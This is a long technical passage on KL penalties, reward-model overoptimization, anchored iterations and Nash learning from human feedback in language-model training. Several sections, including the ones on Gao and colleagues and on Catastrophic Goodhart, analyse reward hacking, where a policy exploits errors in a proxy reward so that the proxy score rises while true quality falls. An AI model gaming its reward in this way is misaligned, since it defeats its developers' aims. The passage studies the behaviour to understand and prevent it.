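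The proxy reward fits the theory less well. With exact steps, it too should depend only on the KL divergence, but runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward at the same divergence. The two kinds of run must therefore have reached different policies, even though the difference did not show up in the gold reward. Because the penalty only widened the gap between proxy and gold, the team set it to zero in all their other experiments. However, according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty towards a reference as of 2026.

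Gao and colleagues also found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The exact path predicts this, because for small tilts the divergence is about (ηT)²/2 times the variance of the reward. But this is weak evidence for the exact path, since any policy that moves steadily in one direction shows the same pattern. They also remark that PPO's limit on movement from the last policy makes the divergence from the starting model grow much more slowly. This pace setting therefore changes the outcome of a finite run, as the formula for β_eff implies. However, the limit also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, which they could not explain and exact steps do not predict.

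### Later tests

The curve also fits results outside PPO. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to their results, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

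Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-reward design with newer models. They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it, and then used GRPO to train policies on the smaller judges' scores. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, the training score kept rising while the gold score fell. Reward hacking was similar at each KL penalty weight they tried. A large enough weight must prevent hacking, because it holds the policy at the reference, so the result applies only to the range they tested. Within that range, it is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty doesn't make the policy any better at a given distance from the reference.

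Other results limit the claim. The image-model study that introduced Flow-GRPO found that a KL penalty was not equivalent to early stopping. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties of several strengths with a method that keeps the policy to responses like those the reward model was trained on. This method avoided overoptimization even at large divergences from the starting model, while the runs with KL penalties overoptimized at smaller ones. Policies with the same KL divergence can therefore have quite different gold rewards if they moved in different directions. Gao and colleagues advise against using the divergence to compare how far different algorithms have optimized.

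### Why real runs leave the path

A tilted distribution has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence. If another policy had a higher reward at the same divergence, it would also score higher on the regularized objective, and the tilted distribution would not be the optimum. So if any method gets more proxy reward than PPO at the same divergence, PPO is not following the path of tilted distributions.

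Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, is such a method. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the method's KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats even for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Their PPO runs were therefore well off the path of tilted distributions, even though the runs' gold rewards fell on one curve.

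One cause is that an ordinary gradient step differs from an exact mirror-descent step. An exact step without a penalty changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward, up to a shared constant. For a policy stored as a table of logits, which are log-probabilities before normalization, the gradient of the expected reward is

π(y) (r(y) − E[r])

The extra factor π(y) makes rare responses move slowly. In the three-response example, neighbouring responses differ in reward by 1, so an exact step raises the log-ratios of the second response to the first and of the third to the second by the same amount. A gradient step from the reference raises the first log-ratio by 0.44 times the learning rate but the second by only 0.17 times, so the policy leaves the path after a single step. With a penalty, π_β is still the only full-support policy at which the gradient vanishes, so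 the endpoint is unaffected. But stopped runs with and without a penalty no longer match.

Prompts also progress at different speeds. In the exact calculation, every prompt has the same effective weight after T updates. But Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a neural network uses the same parameters to respond to many prompts, so it can only approximate what would be best for each. Responses to some prompts may be close to their optimum when responses to others have hardly changed, and stopping early leaves these differences in place.

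Uneven progress across prompts uses more KL divergence than the same average reward gain requires. In Mroueh's analysis, the best policy under a limit on the KL divergence averaged over prompts has the same penalty weight for every prompt. Suppose two prompts have normally distributed rewards with variance σ² under the reference. A tilt with weight b raises a prompt's mean reward by σ²/b and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2b²) nats. If one prompt reaches b = 2/3 and the other b = 2, the average gain is the same as if both had reached b = 1, but the average KL divergence is 25% higher. A penalty pulls the policy back on the prompts where it has moved furthest, which may be why Gao and colleagues saw more proxy reward at equal divergence when they used one.

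Real runs can also overshoot their final divergence, whereas the divergence of an exact run that starts at the reference only rises. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a standard RLHF run whose KL divergence rose too far and then fell as training converged, producing a hook in the plot of reward against KL. A rule that stops training at a target divergence could end such a run too early, while its divergence is still rising.

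Even the penalty's schedule can affect the result. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared two schedules with the same theoretical optimum and got different results. They argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp peaks in the proxy reward, and that some ways of training steer the network towards flatter regions where the proxy is more accurate. If they are right, the path training takes through parameter space affects the result in a way that neither β nor the KL divergence captures.

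### KL budgets and adaptive controllers

Instead of choosing a penalty weight, a team can choose how far the policy may go. The problem is then to maximize E[r] subject to

KL(π || π_ref) ≤ Δ

where Δ is the *KL budget*. The solution is again a tilted distribution, with the weight β that makes its divergence equal to Δ.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that a KL penalty and a KL budget are equivalent. A policy that is optimal for some penalty weight is also optimal for a budget equal to the divergence it reaches. Conversely, the optimal policy for a given budget is optimal for some penalty weight, which may be zero. The converse relies on expected reward being linear in the probabilities, KL divergence being convex, and some policy lying strictly inside the budget (*Slater's condition*). Any positive budget meets Slater's condition, because the reference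 has a divergence of zero from itself. The policies that a real network can represent needn't form a convex set, so there may be budgets for which no penalty weight produces the best policy.

The budget also has to bind. In the three-response example, β = 1 corresponds to a budget of 0.32 nats and β = 0.5 to 0.92 nats. Always giving the best response uses −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats, so a budget above that changes nothing and the matching penalty weight is zero. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds the same boundary for a budget on a different distribution. A budget of zero allows only the reference, which a finite penalty reaches only if every response has the same reward.

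Training code usually enforces a budget indirectly, through an adaptive controller that adjusts β to hold the divergence near a target, as in early RLHF. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe this as common practice in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The fixed-point test now has to cover both the policy and β. The controller leaves β unchanged only when the divergence equals the target, and the policy stops changing only at π_β. So the target sets the endpoint, and β is an output of the run. If someone doubles the reward, the controller settles at twice the β and the policy ends in the same place, whereas with a fixed β it would end further from the reference.

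The starting value of β and the speed of the controller are pace settings if the controller settles, but they can decide the result of a short run. The early RLHF controller can change β by at most 2% per update, so it needs about 35 updates to halve β and about 115 to reduce it tenfold. It can also overshoot, because a new run starts with a divergence of zero. The controller therefore begins by lowering β, which may be too low by the time the divergence reaches the target.

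### Two algorithms with one objective

If β sets the endpoint, different algorithms that optimize the same objective should end with the same trade-off between reward and KL. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, tested this with an algorithm quite unlike PPO. KL-regularized Q-learning (KLQ) trains the model to predict how much regularized reward will follow each possible next token. It writes this prediction as

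Q = β log( π / π_ref ) + V

where V is a learned estimate of the value of the text so far. The equation is the tilted distribution rearranged, so fitting Q to the observed returns updates the policy too.

Brown and colleagues also connect KLQ to the update with two penalties. They show that moving Q only a fraction α of the way towards its new estimate each round is equivalent to a penalized PPO step with a weight of β on the reference and β(1 − α)/α on the last policy. Setting the last policy's weight to 1/η gives α = ηβ/(1+ηβ), which is the share of π_β in the geometric average that each exact update takes. In their experiments they set α to 1, so there was no explicit penalty for moving away from the last policy.

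The team trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and to reply in conversations, varying β for both algorithms. At the end of training, KLQ and PPO had similar curves of reward against KL divergence. A shared endpoint would produce this similarity, but the test could not have detected a small difference. The runs were short, at 75,000 responses each, and the curves were noisy enough that more KL did not always mean more reward.

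GPT-4o mini, as judge, nevertheless preferred KLQ's responses at every β on both tasks. The comparisons used only 32 prompts per task, the same ones for every β, so they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. If the preference is real, the two algorithms reached different policies with similar reward and KL, so matching curves do not show that two algorithms end at the same policy.

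### When the endpoint itself is bad

Convergence to π_β guarantees only the best trade-off between the proxy reward and KL. To study how this affects quality, Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the error. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

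They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They construct such a policy by raising the probability of a reward above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Responses with these rewards then add at least about c to the average, however rare they are. Suppose the reference exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t², and let c = 10. The KL divergence is then about 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 nats for t = 1,000,000. If the probability were exp(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases. When the extreme rewards come from errors, such a policy can have a very high average proxy reward while its true value is no higher than the reference's.

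In this idealized setting the tilted distribution doesn't exist, because the normalizing sum Z is infinite for every β. A language model has a finite number of responses up to a given length, so Z is finite and the endpoint is well defined, but the endpoint can have the same fault. Suppose the running example has a fourth response, with a reference probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 30 and a gold reward of 0. The endpoint gives this response about 2% of the time at β = 3 and 68% of the time at β = 2. Between the reference and the β = 2 endpoint, the expected proxy reward rises from 0.7 to about 21, while the expected gold reward falls from 0.40 to 0.16.

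A real run might never reach its endpoint. If training samples 64 responses per visit to the prompt, the fourth response initially appears about once in 16,000 visits, and training has no direct evidence of its reward until it appears. A run that stops early can therefore be better than its endpoint.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V is itself light-tailed with no upper bound, then the true value at the optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero. The factor exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so V and X stay independent in every tilted distribution. The covariance of V with U is therefore the variance of V, which is positive, so by the covariance rule the true value keeps rising as β falls. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore have another cause, such as errors that depend on the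 type of response, and Kwa and colleagues agree that independence probably fails in practice.

To see which case applies to existing reward models, they examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards of responses written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, though the results for random token sequences were less clear for the larger reward model. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences did not find a way to raise the average reward substantially with little KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results make the extreme case unlikely for the models tested, but they are only weak evidence about rewards from other sources.

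The problem remains under a KL budget. Kwa and colleagues expect that under heavy-tailed errors, a policy held at a fixed divergence would gain almost no true value, because making the hacked responses more extreme raises the reward more than improving the others does. This part of their argument rests on a toy model, not a theorem. They suggest using a bounded or light-tailed reward, which requires no change to the KL settings.

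Wang and colleagues also changed the reward, adding a bonus that hedges against errors in the proxy and leaving out the explicit KL penalty. In their benchmark, their method's gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Because these are peak values, stopping those GRPO and PPO runs at a better time could not have closed the gap.

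## Anchored iterations and preferences that form cycles

When several responses tie for the highest reward, the exact update without a reference penalty has many possible endpoints, and the starting policy determines which one it reaches. One method from optimization theory for selecting among many fixed points is to mix a fixed *anchor* into every step. Anchors also help when people's preferences form a cycle, which no reward function can represent.

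### Averaging and anchoring

A map T is a *contraction* if it shrinks the distance between any two points by at least some fixed factor. It then has exactly one fixed point, and applying T repeatedly leads there from anywhere. A *nonexpansive* map only has to avoid increasing distances:

‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

Such a map can have many fixed points, and applying it repeatedly may not lead to any of them. A rotation of the plane, for example, moves every point around the centre at a constant distance.

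The *Krasnosel'skii–Mann iteration* deals with the circling by moving only part of the way each time:

x_{k+1} = (1 − α_k) x_k + α_k T(x_k)

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of Two Fixed-Point Algorithms in Hilbert Spaces*, give a computer-checked proof that this iteration converges to a fixed point if one exists and the sum of α_k(1 − α_k) is infinite. The theorem doesn't identify which fixed point, and that can depend on α, even though α looks like a step size. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence analysis of the Halpern iteration with adaptive anchoring parameters*, give an example of a map that takes a point in the plane to the nearest point with x + y ≥ 2, and then to the nearest point on the line y = 2. Its fixed points are the points (x, 2) with x ≥ 0. Starting from (0, 0), the iteration ends at (1, 2) with α = 1 and at (0.625, 2) with α = 0.5.

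The *Halpern iteration* uses an anchor, which is usually the starting point:

x_{k+1} = λ_k x_0 + (1 − λ_k) T(x_k)

In a Hilbert space, where distances and angles work as in ordinary geometry, the classical theorem gives conditions under which x_k converges to the fixed point nearest the anchor. The weight λ_k must tend to zero, or the anchor would hold x_k away from the fixed points. The sum of the weights must be infinite, or the anchor's pull would fade before it had overridden the effect of the path. He, Xu and colleagues point out that these two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The theorem also needs one more mild condition, for example that the step-to-step changes in λ_k have a finite sum. The usual choice, λ_k = 1/(k+2), meets all three.

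In the example, this choice takes the iteration from (0, 0) to (0, 2), the nearest fixed point. He, Xu and colleagues also propose an adaptive rule that makes the weights shrink faster when progress is good. On this map, the adaptive rule shrinks the weights so fast that their sum is finite, and the iteration ends at about (0.44, 2) instead.

For λ_k = 1/(k+2), Lieder proved in 2021 that

‖x_k − T(x_k)‖ ≤ 2‖x_0 − x*‖ / (k+1)

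where x* is any fixed point. The bound concerns how far T would still move x_k, which can be small while x_k is far from its limit. He and Dong (2026), in *Convergence rate of the Halpern iterations with possibly distinct anchor and initial guess*, extend it to runs that start somewhere other than the anchor. They show that after k steps, the gap between two runs with the same anchor is at most 1/(k+1) of what it was at the start. The anchor therefore affects the limit, while the starting point affects only the route.

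If T is a contraction, it has only one fixed point, so an anchor whose weight fades can affect only the pace. *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring* (Lee and Ryu, 2023) applies such an anchor in reinforcement learning. Value iteration estimates the future reward from each situation by repeatedly applying the *Bellman operator*, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. This operator is a contraction when the discount factor γ is below 1. Lee and Ryu mix the initial estimate into each step and bound the *Bellman error*, which is how much one more application of the operator would change the estimates. For γ = 0.999 and 100 steps of evaluating a fixed policy, their bound is about 0.02 times the initial distance from the solution, compared with 1.8 times for plain value iteration. However, their bound on the distance to the solution is about 23 times the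 bound for plain value iteration in the same case.

Without discounting, the Bellman operator can have many fixed points. Lee and Ryu prove that their method still converges to one of them if one exists and if applying the operator once to the initial estimates lowers none of them. They don't prove that it converges to the nearest one. The Hilbert-space theorem doesn't show this either, because Bellman operators are nonexpansive when distance is measured by the largest single difference between estimates, and that distance does not come from a Hilbert space.

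### Mixing the reference into each policy update

The policy version of an anchor averages log-probabilities. It first takes a mirror-descent step on the reward and then mixes in the reference with weight λ:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^λ · [π_t(y) exp(η r(y))]^(1−λ)

If the run starts at the reference, log(π_t/π_ref) is always a multiple w_t of the reward plus a constant. The effective penalty weight is 1/w_t, and the update gives

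w_{t+1} = (1 − λ)(w_t + η)

For constant λ this settles at w = (1 − λ)η/λ, so the run ends at the tilted distribution with an effective penalty weight of

β_eff = λ / ((1 − λ)η)

The step size η now affects the endpoint but not the pace, since each update leaves a fraction 1 − λ of the remaining gap whatever η is. If a team fixes λ at 0.1 and lowers η from 1 to 0.1 to make training steadier, the effective weight rises from 0.11 to 1.11. In the three-response example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, this lowers the probability of the best response at the endpoint from over 99.9% to 49%.

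η cancels only if λ changes with it in the right way, λ = ηβ/(1+ηβ), and the effective weight is then β. This is exactly the mixture that the joint proximal step produces. Adding both penalties to one objective therefore protects the endpoint from changes in the step size, and a separately chosen anchor weight does not.

With a fading weight, λ_t = 1/(t+2), the recursion gives w_t = ηt/2. The tilt grows without limit, half as fast as in a run with no anchor, and the policy converges to the reference restricted to the best responses. This policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any that uses only those responses, so the result resembles Halpern's.

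The anchor's effect on the limit is visible when the starting policy differs from the reference. Suppose the rewards are 0, 2 and 2, the reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the starting policy is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Without an anchor, the run ends at (0, 0.2, 0.8), which keeps the starting ratio between the two tied responses. With λ_t = 1/(t+2), it ends at (0, 0.6, 0.4), which has the reference's ratio. With λ_t = 1/(t+2)², whose sum is finite, half of the log-ratio between the starting policy and the reference remains, and the run ends at about (0, 0.38, 0.62).

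| Weight on the reference | Limit for a fixed reward | What decides the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ηβ/(1+ηβ) | Tilted distribution with weight β | Reference, β |
| Constant λ | Tilted distribution with weight λ/((1−λ)η) | Reference, λ, η |
| 1/(t+2) | Reference restricted to the best responses | Reference |
| 1/(t+2)² | Geometric average of reference and starting policy, restricted to the best responses | Reference, starting policy, schedule |
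| 0 | Starting policy restricted to the best responses | Starting policy |

These limits have to be derived from the recursion itself because Halpern's theorem does not cover this case. KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so it isn't a distance in the theorem's sense. *On the Rate of Asymptotic Regularity of Iterative Methods for Nonexpansive Mappings* (2025) describes an extension to certain curved spaces, but these still need a true distance. Measuring ordinary distance between log-probabilities doesn't help either, because the reward step adds ηr to them at every update and so has no fixed point unless all rewards are equal. Value iteration for long-run average reward has the same difficulty, and showing that anchoring works there required a separate analysis, given in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

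### Why training goes round in circles

A reward function gives each response one score, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. A group's preferences needn't obey this rule. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population with three equally common types of people. One type prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and the last prefers C to A, and each is indifferent about the other two pairs. A randomly chosen person then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3.

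If the type that prefers A to B becomes slightly rarer, a reward model gives B the highest score, and maximizing that score without a penalty produces B every time. If that type becomes slightly more common, the result jumps to A. This jump happens only without a reference penalty, because with a fixed β a small change in the reward shifts the tilted distribution only slightly. But even with the penalty, the result would be based on scores that don't match what people prefer.

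The alternative is to work with the preferences directly. P(y ≻ π) is the probability that a person prefers response y to one drawn from the policy π. A policy is a *Nash equilibrium* if no other policy beats it more than half the time. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of 1/3 in the balanced cycle, and the probabilities stay close to 1/3, without any jump, in the unbalanced versions.

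A natural way to look for the equilibrium is *self-play*, in which the policy competes against itself and takes a mirror-descent step on its win rate:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

On a cycle this fails for every step size. Let u be the equilibrium, with probability 1/3 for each response. Its divergence from the current policy changes by

KL(u || π_{t+1}) − KL(u || π_t) = log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) − η/2

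A policy beats itself half the time, so the average of P(y ≻ π_t) over the policy's own responses is 1/2. The logarithm of the average of an exponential is at least the average of the exponent, so the right-hand side is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. Each update therefore moves the policy further from the equilibrium. Training shifts probability toward whichever response beats the currently popular one, but by the time the new one becomes popular, another response beats it.

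The table shows a sharper cycle, in which the preferred response in each pair always wins. Both runs start from the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 2, and one adds a penalty with β = 0.5 for moving away from that policy.

| Updates | No reference penalty | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.22, 0.24) | (0.52, 0.26, 0.22) |
| 5 | (0.18, 0.16, 0.66) | (0.50, 0.24, 0.26) |
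| 10 | (0.10, 0.80, 0.09) | (0.50, 0.24, 0.26) |
| 16 | (0.90, 0.03, 0.07) | (0.50, 0.24, 0.26) |

Without the penalty, the lead passes from A to C to B and back to A, and each leader is more dominant than the one before. The final favourite therefore depends on when the run stops. With smaller steps, these swings still grow, but more slowly.

With the penalty, a fixed point has to satisfy

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π*) / β )

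This is the tilted distribution with the win rate against π* itself as the reward. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. Its location depends on β and is about (0.51, 0.26, 0.23) for β = 1 and (0.375, 0.277, 0.347) for β = 0.1. A weaker anchor (smaller β) brings the policy closer to the unpenalized equilibrium.

A weak anchor also makes the step size critical. If the reference is uniform, a calculation near the equilibrium shows that each update multiplies the distance to it by √(1 + η²/12)/(1+ηβ). For β = 0.1, the distance shrinks only if η is less than about 2.7. Removing the penalty on the last policy, which means letting η grow without limit, works only for β above 0.29. This agrees with *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), which regards a last-policy penalty as necessary in general for the current policy to converge exponentially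 fast. As in magnetic mirror descent, η determines whether the run reaches the equilibrium set by β.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues call the search for this equilibrium *Nash learning from human feedback*. Older methods often guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and storing that many language models is expensive. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, makes the current policy converge. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, and then takes a mirror-descent step from that mixture, with the mixture as the opponent:

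π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix))

The paper writes τ for β. Here the preference step comes after the mixing, so with a fixed reward, a mixture weight of ηβ would give an effective penalty weight of exactly β, and η would cancel. In a game, η does not quite cancel, because the policy at a fixed point has adapted to π_mix, which lies between that policy and the reference, whereas the equilibrium policy has adapted to itself. In the example with β = 0.5, a constant step of η = 1 ends at about (0.517, 0.226, 0.257), while the equilibrium is (0.497, 0.241, 0.262).

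The convergence theorem allows for this error:

KL(π* || π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π* || π_t) + 2η²

With a constant η, the bound levels off at 2η/β. To remove this remaining error, Munos and colleagues use a shrinking step, η_t = 2/(β(t+2)), and prove that after T updates the divergence is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). The reference's share in the mixture shrinks as 2/(t+2), much like a Halpern weight. The policy still doesn't converge to the unpenalized solution, because the preference step shrinks at the same rate and the ratio of the reference's share to that step stays at β.

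The version for language models replaces the exact update with policy gradients and makes the mixture weight a separate setting. The weight changes the policy's opponent at the fixed point, so it is an endpoint setting. At a weight of 0, the method is self-play and is meant to reach the equilibrium of the penalized game. At 1, the opponent is always the reference, and the endpoint is an ordinary tilted distribution whose reward is the win rate against the reference.

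Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model, as the judge. The model with a mixture weight of 0.125 beat the self-play model in 59.2% of comparisons and a model trained with a reward function in 59.8%. The model trained only against the reference beat the reward-trained one in 14.8%. The runs used the same untuned hyperparameters, and the team warns against reading the results as a ranking of methods. The results suggest that the choice of opponent matters, but they don't show that an exact equilibrium is best, since the best models had a mixture weight that moves them away from it.

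### Two anchors in language-model training

Nash-MD has to sample from a geometric mixture of two language models, which is slow. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) estimated that it would take around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration in their setting, and they left it out of their language-model tests. Their own method penalizes the policy for diverging from the fixed reference and from a recent copy of itself. In the method's exact form, each round finds the equilibrium of the game with both penalties, and that equilibrium becomes the copy used in the next round.

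This differs from the spiralling update in one respect. The policy's opponent in each round is the policy that the round will produce, not the one it started from. With that change the inequality on the cycle reverses, and every round brings the policy closer to the equilibrium. Written with the weight on the copy as 1/η, their theorem says

KL(π* || π_k) ≤ (1 + ηβ/2)^(−k) · KL(π* || π_0) + error

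The error comes from solving each round only approximately. A larger η reduces the number of rounds needed but makes each one harder to solve. The equilibrium π* depends only on the preferences, β and the reference policy, so η affects only the pace as long as each round is solved well.

Solving every round fully would take too much computation, so the practical version, Nash Prox, updates the copy as a moving average of the policy's parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues first tested it on synthetic games in which preferences do not fit a reward model. With the copy weighted ten times as heavily as the reference, Nash Prox ended closer to the equilibrium than all the baselines, averaged over 25 random seeds. The baselines did not improve steadily, and one of them, Online DPO, diverged, which is unsurprising because it isn't designed to find the equilibrium.

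The language-model test used Gemma-3-4B as the model to fine-tune. A 2-billion-parameter model judged pairs of responses during training, and a separate model, Gemma-3-27B, judged the results. The margins of error are 99.9% confidence intervals.

| Opponent | Win rate of Nash Prox |
|---|---|
| Model before preference training | 94.3% ± 1.0 |
| Online DPO | 53.4% ± 1.7 |
| Online IPO | 56.3% ± 1.7 |

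The comparison with Online IPO is the most informative because Online IPO has the same expected gradient as self-play in the penalized game. Tiapkin and colleagues describe the extra penalty towards the trailing copy as the main difference between the two methods. Both have the same equilibrium at equal β, so a lead of this kind would come from stability or speed in a finite run, though it could also come from a difference in β or other tuned settings. The intervals reflect the number of comparisons and can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. The test also doesn't establish that cycles in the preferences were the problem, since steadier optimization could help with preferences that have no cycles too.

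### Moving the anchor to remove its bias

With a fixed reference, the policy ends at the equilibrium of the penalized game, which is not the equilibrium of the preferences themselves. Lowering β reduces this bias but makes training less stable. The other option is to keep β fixed and move the reference by training until the penalized game is nearly solved, making the resulting policy the new reference, and repeating. Both regularized Nash dynamics, a method for games such as poker, and COMAL, a 2024 method for language models, work this way.

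In exact form, each round gives

π_{n+1}(y) ∝ π_n(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_{n+1}) / β )

The opponent is again the new policy, so when preferences form a cycle, every round moves the policy closer to the equilibrium. With β = 0.5, the first round moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.497, 0.241, 0.262), and the second reaches about (0.448, 0.218, 0.334). Near the limit of one third each, each round leaves about 87% of the remaining gap when β = 0.5 and 33% when β = 0.1. The penalty weight β now affects only how many rounds the run needs and how hard each round is.

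*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) summarizes the theoretical guarantees for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With periodic resets, regularized Nash dynamics provably converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet is guaranteed to converge only to a penalized equilibrium, which an opponent can still exploit to some extent.

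If the reference is reset after every update, the two penalties pull towards the same policy and act as one. The method then becomes self-play without an anchor, with a step size of η/(1+ηβ), and spirals outwards. *NashPG* (2025) resets the reference after every K policy-gradient updates and can use PPO for the updates in between. On a cyclic game, K has to be large enough for the policy to settle near each penalized equilibrium, so the reset interval can determine whether the run converges.

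*Optimistic* updates can also stop the circling, without an anchor. They extrapolate from the last two steps, replacing the current win rate P_t with 2P_t − P_{t−1} to anticipate the opponent's next move. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that these updates reach the original equilibrium at a geometric rate after an initial phase, with no reference penalty. The guarantee requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. The cycle of three responses has such an equilibrium, but a language model probably does not, because gibberish would have to do as well against the equilibrium as a good answer does.

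Whether to remove the bias depends on why the penalty was there. Munos and colleagues include it partly because the preference model may be more accurate for responses like those the reference produces. With a moving reference, the penalty no longer keeps the policy near those responses, and training converges to the equilibrium of the learned preferences, including their errors.

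## What changes when the reference is replaced during training

A moving reference removes the limit on drift in ordinary reward training too. Resets divide a run into *stages*, and when the reward is fixed, an exact formula gives the effect of each reset.

### Every stage adds the same tilt

Suppose that training solves each stage fully. The first stage starts from the original reference π_0 and ends at its tilted distribution, which is proportional to π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β). After the reset, that policy is the reference, and the second stage multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β) again. After k stages,

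π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

Ackermann and colleagues show in an appendix that this is the tilted distribution of the original reference with a penalty weight of β/k. If β differs between stages, the reciprocals add, so the effective weight is 1/(1/β_1 + … + 1/β_k).

The same formula describes k updates with step size η = 1/β when the only penalty is for moving away from the previous policy. With resets, the reference plays the role of that previous policy but changes less often. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same connection to mirror descent and notes that each unfinished stage adds an error to the exact step.

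If training runs for a fixed number of stages k, the endpoint depends on k/β, where β is the penalty weight. Three stages at β = 0.3 end where a single stage at β = 0.1 would, so the number of resets helps decide where training ends. If the resets continue indefinitely, the policy converges to π_0 restricted to the highest-reward responses. β then affects only how many stages this takes, whereas with a frozen reference it sets the endpoint.

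The table applies this to the three-response example, with β = 1, proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and gold rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5.

| Stages | Equivalent β | Policy | KL from the original reference | KL from the stage's own reference | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0 | – | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
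| 3 | 0.33 | (0.01, 0.07, 0.93) | 1.29 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.2 | (0.00, 0.01, 0.99) | 1.55 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Limit | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.61 | 0 | 0.50 |

Training code usually logs the divergence from the current reference. In this example, that divergence falls from 0.32 to 0.01 while the policy moves almost five times as far from the original model, and the gold reward is already falling by the third stage. A team that resets the reference therefore needs to keep a copy of the original model to measure how far the policy has moved from it.

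In practice, stages often end before they converge. In the exact calculation, m updates of step size η complete a share f = 1 − (1+ηβ)^(−m) of a stage, so k such stages give an effective weight of β/(kf). With β = 1, η = 0.1 and 100 updates in total, a single stage gives an effective weight of 1.00, five stages of 20 updates give 0.23, and a reset after every update gives 0.11. A run with no reference penalty would give 0.10, so resetting after every update almost cancels the penalty. In this example, it lowers the effective weight by a factor of about nine compared with never resetting, even though the total number of updates is the same.

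### Momentum across stages

*Iterative DPO* is a common method with resets. Each stage runs direct preference optimization with the latest policy as the reference, on new pairs of responses from that policy. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, add momentum to it. Write π̂_k for the policy that stage k produces. The next stage uses as its reference

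π_k(y) ∝ π̂_k(y) · ( π̂_k(y) / π̂_{k−1}(y) )^α

This continues in the direction of the latest change by a fraction α, between 0 and 1. With a fixed reward, the first stage produces a tilt of r/β, the extrapolation raises it to (1+α) r/β, and the second stage ends at (2+α) r/β. According to the paper's closed form, the tilt after k stages is r/β times

Σ_{j=1}^{k} (1 − α^j) / (1 − α)

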